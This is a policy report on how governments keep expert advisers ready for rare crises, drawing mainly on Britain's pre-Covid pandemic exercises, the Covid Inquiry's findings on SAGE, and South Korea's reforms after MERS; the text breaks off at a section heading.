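# Keeping expert advisers ready for rare crises, from pandemics, nuclear crises and bank failures to advanced AI

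## Why governments keep advisers for rare crises

Governments occasionally have to decide within hours how to respond to an event that almost nobody in office has handled before, such as an unfamiliar virus, a stolen nuclear weapon, or a large bank that will run out of cash by Monday. The decision-maker is the minister, president or agency head who must choose, and an adviser informs that choice without making it. Governments cannot train advisers that quickly, so many try to maintain a standing advisory capacity, meaning the people, records, working relationships and authority that stay in place between crises so that leaders can get expert advice at once.

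*Transboundary Crises Through the Eyes of Policymakers* (2014) reports a growing consensus among researchers that an event is a crisis when policymakers see a serious threat to their organisation's basic values, have little time to act, and did not anticipate the situation. British law defines an emergency as an event that causes or may cause serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to national security, whether or not anyone anticipated it. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's standing guide to how central departments manage a crisis, also sorts crises by speed. A rising-tide crisis, such as an outbreak of a new disease abroad, gives days, weeks or even months of notice, so a government has time to look for experts. A rapid-onset crisis, such as a cyberattack on the health service, gives little or no notice, so the government must rely mostly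 on experts it already knows.

### What an adviser has to supply

A crisis adviser needs to understand the event, know which powers and tools the government has, and have enough of the decision-maker's trust to influence the decision.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "sense-making" in *Scientific Advice During Crises* for understanding the event. A small Dutch crisis shows how much can depend on it. In August 2002 a tank wagon of acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical, was leaking at the central station in Amersfoort. Officials closed the nearby roads and railways without knowing what had caused the leak or whether the wagon might explode. They called in the chemical company DSM and two railway companies, which advised that the train was safe to move, and moving it ended the crisis. *The role of external experts in crisis situations* (Broekema, van Eijk and Torenvlied,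 2018), a study of 60 Dutch crises, opens with this case. It also describes how a container ship carrying hazardous substances ran aground in the Westerschelde estuary in 2005. Two expert agencies and the fire department each calculated how far the danger would reach, and their widely differing answers made the decision harder.

A minister who knows what is wrong still needs to know what the state may lawfully do about it, and which office could do it within days. *Policy making in a crisis*, a guide for civil servants from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives two examples from the Covid-19 pandemic. Rishi Sunak, then finance minister, involved the tax authority's operational staff from the outset in designing the furlough scheme, which subsidised wages, so they could point out early what would be hard to deliver. The Bounce Back Loan scheme for businesses went from proposal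 to launch within two weeks, and the government produced its fraud assessment only after the scheme was live. The government estimated that this oversight cost between £3.3 billion and £7.7 billion. Furlough had some fraud too, so the comparison is loose, but it does show how people who know the workings of government can help.

Trust is harder to build once a crisis has begun. Decision-makers have to weigh scientific advice against political, diplomatic, economic and logistical considerations, and a minister who has just met an adviser has little basis for judging how much weight the advice deserves. The OECD recommends building trust beforehand, through networks of scientists and crisis exercises that include them. Elections undo some of that work. Civil Service World's *Crises can strike at any moment* points out that when a crisis comes early in a term, neither the new ministers nor their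 advisers will have had time for the Cabinet Office's disaster training. Trust can also collapse in public. During the 2009 flu pandemic, a virologist who had become a public face of the Dutch response drew heavy criticism after journalists found that he had interests in the pharmaceutical industry. Decision-makers can also defer to experts too much. Broekema and colleagues note that crisis managers often find it difficult to disregard an expert's advice once they have asked for it.

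Some experimental evidence suggests that familiarity and trust help. Sommer and Pearson (2007) studied 191 people in 37 teams during crisis simulations lasting several hours. Teams reached creative decisions when they were familiar with possible solutions, trusted their teammates and intended to be creative. This is a correlation across 37 teams, and trust between teammates differs from a president's trust in a physicist.

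### The parts of a standing capacity

A standing advisory capacity has at least five parts: people, documents, relationships, legal authority and practice. A government can lose any one of them while the others appear intact.

An imaginary agriculture ministry has a unit for foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock virus. The unit has six vets who worked through the last outbreak, and it holds a rehearsal every spring. It also has a binder of instructions, private phone numbers for the minister's office and the haulage firms, and the legal power to close farms.

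- The vets retire. Everything else remains, but nobody recalls that last time the lorries ran out before the disinfectant did.
- The vets stay, and the binder goes missing in an office move. They remember most of it, each a little differently.
- An election brings in a new minister with new staff, and the number in the binder rings in an empty room.
- Parliament hands the power to close farms to regional governments. The unit is as expert as ever and can now only recommend.
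- The ministry cancels the spring rehearsal to save money. Five years later the people, papers, contacts and powers are all there, and on the first morning of an outbreak the vets and the police each wait for the other to block the road.

Atrophy means this kind of gradual loss, whether from disuse, departures, budget cuts or inattention. Outsiders can easily see some of it, such as the loss of vets, by counting staff, but they can't tell from a headcount that the minister's office has stopped answering advisers' calls.

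The vets take two kinds of knowledge with them. Institutional memory is what an organisation still knows after the people who learned it have left, and a good archive can preserve a fair amount of it. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a job and working beside others, and documents do not fully capture it. The Institute for Government finds British departments weak at keeping both, with crucial experience held by individuals. A long crisis can make this worse, because relentless work drives up staff turnover just when people have learned the most.

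The usual written remedy is a playbook, which sets out in advance the options, powers, contacts and steps for a type of crisis. A well-known example is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's "Doomsday Book" of emergency powers. But playbooks go out of date. The British government first published the guide that became *The Amber Book* in 2010, revised one chapter in 2013, and did not issue another version until April 2025, five years after Covid-19 arrived. The government now promises a full review every five years and after any novel crisis.

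Surge capacity, the ability to add trained people quickly when demand jumps, still depends on a standing team. In the 2008 financial crisis, the British government rapidly put together an expert group with people on loan from banks, law firms and the financial regulator. The Institute for Government attributes this partly to existing relationships. It also advises officials to check beforehand whether their outside contacts have security clearance. Without it, even willing experts may be kept out of meetings.

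### Exercises and the records they leave

Practice mostly means exercises. Three kinds are common, though the terms vary a little between countries. The table draws on *Exercise Descriptions* from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and Ready Scotland's *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2022).

| Exercise | What participants do | What it can test | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
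| Tabletop | Talk through a scenario and their decisions, usually for some hours, without deploying real resources | Whether people understand their roles and the plan makes sense | Real equipment, real movement and usually the real pace of events |
| Command-post (close to FEMA's "functional exercise") | Work in a control room while organisers feed in messages | Decisions, handling of information, communication between agencies | Front-line staff; organisers simulate most movement of people and equipment |
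| Full-scale, or live | Deploy staff and equipment as if the event were real | The whole operational plan, including coordination between agencies | Whatever is too long, dangerous or expensive to stage |

Organisers also choose how much of an exercise to script. In a controlled exercise, they write every event beforehand, which tests specific points thoroughly but may not show whether the plan can cope with the unexpected. In free play, the participants' actions determine what happens next, and Ready Scotland warns that participants may bypass whole areas of the plan that needed testing.

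How useful an exercise is for crisis advice depends a lot on who takes part. For the top tier of Britain's national programme, the UK Resilience Academy's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) strongly encourages ministers to take part and includes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, the country's main body for crisis science, when the scenario calls for it. An exercise in which a junior official stands in for the minister can test the paperwork, but it doesn't help the minister and the scientists get to know each other.

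A red team is a group of outsiders asked to challenge a plan's assumptions and look for ways it could fail. The UK Resilience Academy treats red teaming as a separate skill from exercising, though exercises often include it.

An after-action report records what an exercise or a real crisis revealed and what needs fixing. FEMA pairs the report with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. The British equivalent is the post-exercise report, and the UK Resilience Academy's template has columns for observations, their causes and consequences, and the changes to make. The same guidance suggests that an exercise that demonstrates a perfect plan was a wasted chance to exercise something else. A planners' guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes the intended cycle, in which planners write the plan, train the staff, hold the exercise, amend the plan and start again. The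 weakest step is amending the plan, as Exercise Cygnus, Britain's 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, later showed.

### Paying for something that is seldom used

A standing team of advisers costs money every year, in salaries, security clearances and exercises. In most years there is no crisis to respond to, so an excellent team has no more visible results than a useless one.

Suppose a type of crisis occurs on average once in 25 years, a 4 per cent chance in any year. An official who holds the relevant post for four years has about an 85 per cent chance of leaving without seeing one. Suppose also that a good team would handle such a crisis well nine times in ten, and a poor team five times in ten. If an observer initially thought the country equally likely to have a good team or a poor one, a single success would raise the odds of a good team to only nine to five, and the observer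 would then wait another 25 years, on average, for the next test.

Exercises exist partly to fill that gap. The UK Resilience Academy holds that nobody can consider a plan reliable until an exercise has shown it to be workable. But an exercise gives feedback only on the event its organisers imagined. Ciaran Martin, Hester Kan and Maximillian Fink studied the first six months of Covid-19 in five countries for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Britain's crisis system was highly regarded, but the government had designed and practised it for much shorter and more local emergencies. Martin, Kan and Fink say this partly explains why Britain had not prepared for large-scale testing and had no detailed plan for closing schools. Individual skills also fade between uses, which researchers study as skill decay.

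Governments often find expert advisers during a crisis, so it is reasonable to ask whether they need to keep any in advance. Broekema and colleagues reviewed 114 official evaluations of 60 Dutch crises and found outside experts in 56 of them, with an average of almost seven per crisis. In 67 per cent of cases the relationship began during the crisis, and in more than a quarter the experts volunteered. For example, when a Turkish Airlines plane crashed at Schiphol in 2009, a trauma specialist who happened to be there stepped in to help.

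So improvisation is normal, and the counts alone do not show that advisers found on the day did worse than those the authorities already knew. But the sample probably makes improvisation look better than it would across all crises. It consists largely of fires, accidents, disease outbreaks and public disorder, and leaves out purely political and financial crises. Nine in ten of the experts were organisations, many of which did related work every day. Shell's fire brigade, which helped at a burning chemical plant in 2011, would exist without any government planning. The case for paying to keep expertise ready is strongest where no ordinary business maintains it, as with disarming an improvised nuclear bomb, which few people learn to do in their regular jobs.

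### Crisis advice and the laws that come afterwards

On the first night of a crisis, advisers must work out what the government can do with the powers it has. Later, legislators ask which powers, duties and agencies should exist next time. Answering them also takes expertise, but the work lasts months or years and leaves room for consultation and lobbying, and parliament can amend a bad clause. *The Amber Book* similarly distinguishes the acute phase of a crisis, which requires urgent decisions, from the enduring phase, in which governments respond mainly by changing policy.

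Crisis advice is harder to tell apart from other advice when a parliament passes an emergency law during a crisis. A workable test is whether the decision-maker needs the advice while the crisis is still happening.

Crisis work and policy work support each other. Laws written after one crisis supply the powers for the next, provided that somebody passes the lessons from the crisis team to the policy team. The Institute for Government finds that British departments put minimal effort into this handover. In its starkest example, a coroner issued warnings about high-rise buildings after a fatal fire in 2009 at Lakanal House, a London tower block. The government did not act on them, and the public inquiry into the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire counted such failures to learn among the fire's causes. A country may also pass a careful new law after each disaster but have no staff who have practised using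 it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Public health, nuclear weapons and banking are the most useful fields to compare. In each, the worst emergencies are rare and fast, specialists outside the leader's office hold the relevant knowledge, and governments made preparations that an exercise or a real event later tested. The record includes successes such as South Korea and Taiwan, which reorganised after the earlier coronavirus outbreaks of SARS and MERS, and that preparation helped them against Covid-19. It also includes the White House pandemic office, which successive administrations closed and reopened. Studying only failures would mislead, because even if every failed team had held annual exercises, the exercises would not explain the failures if every successful team had held them too.

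Even so, the record is lopsided, because inquiries follow disasters and few reports cover teams whose advice kept a problem small. Much of the nuclear material is also secret. The evidence is thinnest for the newest case, an AI emergency, which is a fast-moving event in which an AI system's use, failure or newly found capability threatens serious public harm. Governments have far less experience of these than of epidemics or bank runs, so for now most of the evidence on how to keep advisers ready for one has to come from the older fields.

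## Britain's pandemic exercises and scientific advisers before Covid-19

The British government abandoned its written pandemic strategy almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived. A few months earlier, in 2019, the country had appeared to have a complete standing system for expert advice in a pandemic. Besides the strategy, it had several permanent committees of scientists, a national crisis centre called COBR, and a series of outbreak exercises going back to 2003. That year's Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, placed Britain second overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic.

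Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel officials to hand over documents and give evidence. Readers can use its records to trace individual recommendations from an exercise to the point where they stalled. Hallett (2024) concluded in the *Module 1 report* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and learned too little from its own exercises.

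### Plans for influenza and plans for rare infections

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza. Its planners assumed a virus that would make half the population ill and kill 2.5 per cent of those who fell ill. Hallett calculates that this would mean up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020. The planners also assumed that nobody could stop such a virus abroad or on arrival. They therefore aimed to cope with the deaths, perhaps 210,000 to 315,000 in the first 15 weeks, while healthy people carried on with normal life as far as possible. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this approach was a bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus.

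A separate programme covered high consequence infectious diseases, such as Ebola and MERS, a deadly coronavirus infection. Its staff worked on isolating patients and containing disease, but only for small numbers of patients. England's four new treatment centres for airborne infections had two beds each, and Public Health England, then the national public health agency, planned for a few hundred cases at most.

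Planners for rare infections tried to stop outbreaks, but only small ones. Influenza planners considered the whole country but had given up on stopping the virus. Neither group had planned to stop a virus that was spreading nationwide, as Covid-19 did. The exercises tested existing plans, so before 2020 no exercise in any of the UK's four nations rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown.

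The swine flu pandemic of 2009 might have exposed the problem, but it was mild, with 457 deaths in the official UK count. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response for the government, called it "proportionate and effective" and warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett finds that the episode gave governments a false sense of security. Seven years later, participants in a national exercise were still relying on their memories of that mild pandemic instead of the written plans.

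### Exercise Alice

In February 2016 officials from the Department of Health, NHS England and Public Health England met in London for Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for a large outbreak of MERS. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed housing contacts in hotels and whether the law would allow them to restrict anyone's movement. One suggestion was to ask people to isolate at home and offer them daily contact with a health protection specialist.

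The exercise produced 12 actions, including developing a diagnostic test with a plan to scale it up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The Department of Health, which had commissioned the exercise, was responsible for allocating the actions but did not do so. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior official, told the Inquiry that staff had partly pursued some of them. Nobody completed the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine.

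The briefing paper is the more telling omission, because it would have taken little more than an official's time. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian responses might have let it start building testing systems earlier. It had also paused a separate project on East Asian quarantine methods during what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise".

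Local authorities could not have filled the gap, because nobody told them about it. The Local Government Association, which represents English and Welsh councils, did not learn until autumn 2022, through the Inquiry, that Exercise Alice had taken place. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed councils' own planning.

### Exercise Cygnus

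Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was far larger. Over three days, it involved more than 950 people from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the health services, the devolved nations, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons. It was a command-post exercise built around four simulated meetings of COBR. Organisers set it in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

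Because the organisers started the exercise in the seventh week of the pandemic, participants could not practise stopping the virus early, only managing a disaster already under way. They did not do well even at that, and officials concluded, in four main findings and 22 detailed lessons, that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care services and those handling the dead all lacked the capacity to expand. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which officials noted would require a lot of support from the care system.

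The exercise also shows that having a minister take part can be useful. Organisers asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, on the grounds that it would save more lives. He refused. Officials then wrote new protocols for how such decisions should be made and by whom, since Hunt did not think a health secretary was usually the right person to make them.

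### Where the lessons stopped

In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council discussed the lessons of Cygnus, but nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's main conclusion, that the country could not cope. Theresa May, the prime minister, noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The ministers agreed that government should consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow the virus, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. Ministers had therefore discussed the idea of something like a lockdown three years before they ordered one.

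The subcommittee never met again, and the government later abolished it. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, led jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health, took over the work in March 2017. Its April 2017 work plan covered social care, staff absence, excess deaths and a draft emergency law. The plan left out the three ideas on movement, scenarios and radical measures that the ministers had agreed to pursue two months earlier.

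The remaining work soon fell behind. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat, warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources to it. The board had planned to finish everything by early 2018, but in April 2018 ministers reported that there was more to do and promised another update in early 2019. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

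Hancock told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him when he took office, because it meant there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". A new minister can easily check that a board exists, but someone has to keep asking whether it is meeting and whether its work plan matches what ministers asked for.

### The no-deal defence

The usual explanation for the delay is Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 Hammond's secretariat paused everything except no-deal preparations and a few essential activities. Northern Ireland similarly diverted its pandemic work, and Scotland's preparedness board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly for this reason.

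Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy to the pandemic. Michael Gove, who held a senior Cabinet Office post from 2019, agreed. Other evidence to the Inquiry supports part of this: officials understood supply chains better, knew more people in industry, and held larger stocks of critical medicines.

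The surge capacity Dowden describes was no doubt useful, but 15,000 extra officials could not substitute for a detailed plan for quarantine or mass testing developed beforehand. Yellowhammer does not explain the whole delay. The board had missed its first deadline before no-deal planning expanded in the second half of 2018, and Hallett concludes that it would not have finished on time in any case. The Cabinet Office had also shifted staff for at least 32 other emergencies since 2009. Diverting people from preparing for rare crises to dealing with more immediate ones was normal practice, and Yellowhammer was an extreme case.

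Hallett believes Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on all the past exercises. This is persuasive for social care and surge staffing. But finishing the Cygnus list alone would not have produced a system for containing a new virus, because Cygnus was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic and did not test for such a system. Producing one depended on combining Cygnus with Alice, and nobody in the Department of Health or Public Health England had looked at the two together and asked how Britain might slow or stop a new disease nationally.

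### What officials asked the scientists

Scientists on the standing committees might have asked that question. The most relevant committee, the New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group (NERVTAG), advised the Department of Health. Peter Horby, its chair from 2018, told the Inquiry that the department largely set the content of its meetings and did not expect it to look further. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee, said that tasks from ministers and officials left it no time to consider the unexpected. NERVTAG did not advise on hypothetical future viruses. The committee on vaccination had the expertise to consider vaccines for other pandemics, but as far as its chair knew, the department never asked it to.

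Each committee covered its own area, and nobody combined the committees' advice between emergencies. Barclay had assumed that other groups were discussing what NERVTAG did not cover, but he did not know whether they were. Some advisers also heard little about what the government had done with their advice, so they could not tell whether they had answered the right question.

The committees consisted largely of biomedical scientists, and no comparable group of economists or social scientists advised on the effects of a long closure of schools and businesses. The Treasury had no pandemic plan. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for a whole population staying at home for months.

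Senior advisers disagreed about how much freedom such committees should have. Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG from 2014 to 2017 and later became deputy chief medical officer, argued that a government committee should confine its advice to the brief, and that it is not doing its job if it does not answer the requests put to it. On this view, departments should correct a narrow agenda by thinking harder about the questions they ask. This view has some merit because a department can hold a committee to a clear brief, and committees that choose their own topics may duplicate each other's work.

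Its weakness is that officials have to know what to ask. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser from 2013 to 2017, thought that ministers got full value from scientists only if the scientists also volunteered advice on matters they considered important. Hallett sided with Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer from 2019, who proposed that committees spend about 80 per cent of their time on questions the government had asked and 20 per cent on questions it had not, with independent chairs deciding the exact split.

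Whitty's own evidence gives reason to doubt that the 20 per cent would have been enough. He said it would have been "very surprising" for a scientific committee to consider something as drastic as mandatory quarantine between emergencies without a request from a senior politician or someone similar. The rule might well have led NERVTAG to study more viruses, but a minister would probably still have had to ask for work on lockdown, the largest omission.

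### Groupthink and forgotten warnings

Many witnesses, including David Cameron, Osborne, Hunt and Whitty, blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Hallett partly agrees, pointing to three shared beliefs that turned out to be wrong: that Britain was well prepared, that preparing for influenza was enough, and that nobody needed to study measures such as distancing in advance. But she adds that the word only describes an outcome, and that its cause still needs to be explained.

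Two witnesses, Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, the Inquiry's expert on the history of public health structures, rejected the diagnosis of groupthink. Kirchhelle stressed how well known the weaknesses already were, and the exercises largely support him. In 2003, after the UK's single confirmed case of SARS, an exercise called Shipshape had already drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity. Participants in Exercise Alice discussed quarantine at length. People inside the system repeatedly raised the right issues, but in reports that few others saw. Groupthink is a better explanation for the 2011 strategy, since Sally Davies, then chief medical officer, could not recall any debate about including diseases other than influenza.

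Hallett names lost institutional memory as a separate cause and blames it on rapid turnover among ministers and officials. The Cabinet Office's main guidance on emergency preparation, which dated from 2012 and ran to 591 pages, did not make up for the loss. Officials also used terms that hid stalled work, calling unfinished projects "in flight" and those they had stopped "de-prioritised".

Restoring a lapsed advisory group could depend on what individuals remembered. In 2009 the government set up a group to advise on behaviour and communication during swine flu, but no such group was operating when Covid-19 arrived. James Rubin, a professor who remembered the group's work, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) of having raised the matter at an early meeting of the emergency scientific group, which re-established it in February 2020. Rubin called this "convergent thinking", so others may have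 had the same idea, but the government still had to rebuild a useful group during the emergency.

Hallett recommends regularly using red teams from outside the civil service to challenge assumptions. The Ministry of Defence had already published guidance on red teams in 2010, and similar panels had helped with national risk assessments from 2014. At least one of those panels had little say over what it examined, much like NERVTAG. Red teams are unlikely to find what officials have missed if those officials decide what they can examine.

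### SAGE in 2020

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, normally exists only during a crisis. Patrick Vallance, who had succeeded Walport as chief scientific adviser, convened its first precautionary meeting on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, a day before the readiness board finally met again. Hallett (2025) reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE had met 105 times by February 2022 and drawn on more than 350 scientists, who were usually unpaid. Officials had designed SAGE for short, discrete emergencies, and this was its longest activation.

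SAGE succeeded in assembling expertise quickly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* credits it with providing high-quality advice "at extreme pace". Vallance and Whitty trusted each other and spoke several times a day, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, praised the way they presented the science.

SAGE had weaknesses in how it recruited experts and how their advice reached ministers. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces the Inquiry's findings that SAGE found participants through existing networks and professional connections, and relied on people who could get time away from their normal jobs. It had no systematic way to ensure a sufficient breadth of expertise, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland at first had no clear way to join its discussions. In mid-March 2020, shortly before the first lockdown began on 23 March, the government set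 up new ministerial groups. Vallance still presented advice directly in Downing Street, but until a reorganisation in May it was less clear how scientific advice was reaching those groups.

Britain had good advisers but still responded late. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett described the response of all four governments as "too little, too late" and February 2020 as "a lost month". Ministers had relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared. The BBC's health editor, Hugh Pym, reported the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March, and that the experts did not advise a change of policy because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. The lack of large-scale testing was probably part of the reason they did not know. If so, a gap in the preparations also limited what the advisers could tell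 ministers.

A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2024 defended SAGE, arguing that nobody had offered a convincing alternative and that many critics misunderstood its job, which was to advise while elected politicians balanced competing interests. Hallett does not propose replacing SAGE. Her main criticism in the 2024 report is that nothing like it operated between emergencies, when ministers would have had time to question the advice. Whitty said that everyone clamours for scientific advice in an emergency, but between emergencies "you have to kind of elbow your way in".

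### What the government accepted

The government said it broadly agreed with both of Hallett's reports, but it changed or declined several recommendations related to expert advice. The table draws on the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) and the UK Government's March 2026 reply to the second report.

| Hallett's recommendation | The government's answer | Timetable |
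| --- | --- | --- |
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | A pandemic exercise in 2025, then a large national exercise every year | 2026 to 2030 |
| Exercise findings within three months and an action plan within six | Publication of findings, which may take up to 12 months | First test is the 2025 exercise |
| Red teams from outside government | A red-teaming service led by the Government Office for Science, for departments to use case by case | Pilot in autumn 2025, full service due in autumn 2026 |
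| An independent statutory body to advise on and assess preparedness | No new body; panels of experts with outside chairs | Panels due to begin work in April 2026 |
| A register of experts, refreshed through open calls | An existing SAGE register, with open calls as a longer-term ambition | New selection processes during 2026 |
| Standard terms for advisers, with pay where the work takes them from their jobs | Revised terms, and guidance on compensating employers | By 2027 |

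Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, notes that Hallett had ranked the independent body above her other nine recommendations. The government replied that it already received outside scrutiny from auditors, parliamentary committees and expert groups, and that panels could add what was missing. The panels will interview officials, review plans for one major risk at a time, and publish their conclusions alongside the government's account of what it has done, subject to security restrictions. Publishing such reviews would have made the lessons of Cygnus much harder to neglect. But the Cabinet Office instructs the academy that convenes the panels, whereas Hallett wanted a legally independent body with a permanent role in bringing advisers together between crises.

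On 25 March 2026, the government published a successor to the 2011 influenza strategy. The new strategy covers different kinds of pandemic and sets out capabilities to build by 2030. These include better surveillance and a greater ability to offer testing to the whole population, according to Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy*. The UK Government states that the strategy is not a pandemic response plan; separate operational plans are to set out who does what.

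The strategy also draws on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, the national pandemic exercise of autumn 2025 and the largest in British history. As a top-tier exercise, it involved ministers and meetings of COBR. According to a ministerial statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), its three core days, 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered in turn the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Pegasus corrected two of the main faults in Cygnus by giving participants an unfamiliar virus and starting while there was still a chance of containing it.

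The findings published by March 2026 were limited. Before the main exercise, 17 local emergency partnerships took part in a preparatory tabletop, Exercise Solaris, and The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported that they complained of inconsistent guidance and a shortage of resources. The government has said that Pegasus tested key elements of a central taskforce for a long crisis, with liaison officers from the devolved governments, and that communications teams were incorporating the lessons into their plans. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer and the full report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A winter report would come more than a year after the last core day. Hallett's timetable would have required both the findings and an action plan by the end of April 2026.

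## South Korea and Taiwan after SARS and MERS

Exercise Alice called for a briefing paper on South Korea, but nobody in Britain wrote it. The paper would have described a country that had just failed to contain MERS. In 2015 a single traveller brought the virus to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38 in the worst outbreak outside the Middle East. Yet by 9 March 2020, seven weeks after its first Covid-19 case, South Korea could run about 20,000 coronavirus tests a day. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, and in early 2020 it kept Covid-19 almost entirely out.

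### What went wrong in 2015

According to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, South Korea already had a national disaster plan before MERS arrived that set out actions for each phase of an outbreak, and its national disease agency had run a crisis division since 2007.

The agency's laboratories lacked surge capacity. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025), a paper by members of the agency's staff, reports that the agency did every MERS test itself until 30 May, when regional government laboratories joined in. Five commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June. In early June the number of tests kept rising while new cases fell, because the laboratories were still catching up. The hospitals also had no approved test, so they had to use products sold only for research,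 and it took time to work out which were accurate and safe enough.

The government also released too little information about the outbreak, although 44 per cent of those infected were patients who caught the virus in one of 17 hospitals. Critics attacked President Park Geun-hye for being slow and secretive.

South Korea's parliament examined the MERS failure in public. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* describes a special committee that held nine hearings, summoned the directors of the affected hospitals, and asked the state auditor to investigate. The government responded with a reform plan. In Britain, by contrast, a ministerial subcommittee discussed the lessons of Exercise Cygnus once and never met again.

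### What South Korea changed

The new laws provided for 30 epidemic investigators at the health ministry and two in each regional government, an emergency operations centre, and the prompt publication of patients' movements during an outbreak (Shin and Ki, 2026, *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*). The agency's slides, *The current COVID 19 situation and response measures in Republic of Korea* (2020), date the temporary centre to March 2016 and the fully equipped one to January 2019, a year before Covid-19.

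Emergency use authorisation, which lets the drug regulator temporarily permit a test before normal licensing, was probably the change that mattered most in 2020. The agency also set up a standing group with private laboratory experts, and Park and colleagues attribute much of the later cooperation to the trust built there.

Some of the reforms were weaker than they looked. *The direction of restructuring of a Korea field epidemiology training program* found that officers could not continue working as investigators after their training, so the country was not accumulating experience. The agency became independent only in September 2020, so independence cannot explain what it did in January 2020.

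South Korea made some use of its new arrangements before Covid-19. In 2016 officials used emergency authorisation for the first time when they needed tests for Zika virus, and took about 60 days to approve the tests and get private laboratories running. In 2018 another traveller arrived with MERS, and nobody else caught it.

### The December 2019 exercise

In April 2018 the agency formed a task force of microbiologists and virologists to prepare for outbreaks of unknown cause. It sorted diseases into five syndromes (respiratory, haemorrhagic, neurological, rash and diarrhoeal) and wrote a sequence of laboratory tests for each. On 17 December 2019 it tested the respiratory sequence in a tabletop exercise with 22 participants, including department heads, epidemic investigators and laboratory specialists.

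*2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (2020) describes a scenario in which a Korean family of four returns from a tour of China and Hong Kong. The grandfather and father die in hospital, and then a nurse, colleagues and friends fall ill. Participants ruled out Ebola and other known infections, then grew the pathogen in cell cultures, sequenced its genes and found a 97.1 per cent match to a known coronavirus. Meanwhile, investigators traced contacts through interviews, security cameras, card payments and GPS data.

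Kim, Kang and colleagues report in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* that participants in the discussion saw the need for a test that would detect any coronavirus, including one nobody had seen before. This led the agency to build a test that copies two short stretches of a coronavirus gene, which technicians then sequence to identify the virus.

RNZ's *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020) reports that Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, told Reuters its resemblance to real events was "blind luck". Lee also said that the exercise had saved much time. It may have gained South Korea's regional laboratories about a week. They could start with the general coronavirus test between 22 and 24 January. The World Health Organization shared a test for the specific virus on 13 January, and the laboratories had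 all mastered a version of it by 31 January. This rough estimate relies on the agency's own account, as does most of what is known about the exercise.

The scenario ended after four weeks without a new patient, so nobody had to plan for a nationwide epidemic. In that respect the exercise was no more ambitious than Exercise Alice. But the task force that ran it also ran the laboratory response and could act on the lessons itself, whereas the 12 actions from Exercise Alice could not begin until a department assigned them.

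### From the first case to mass testing

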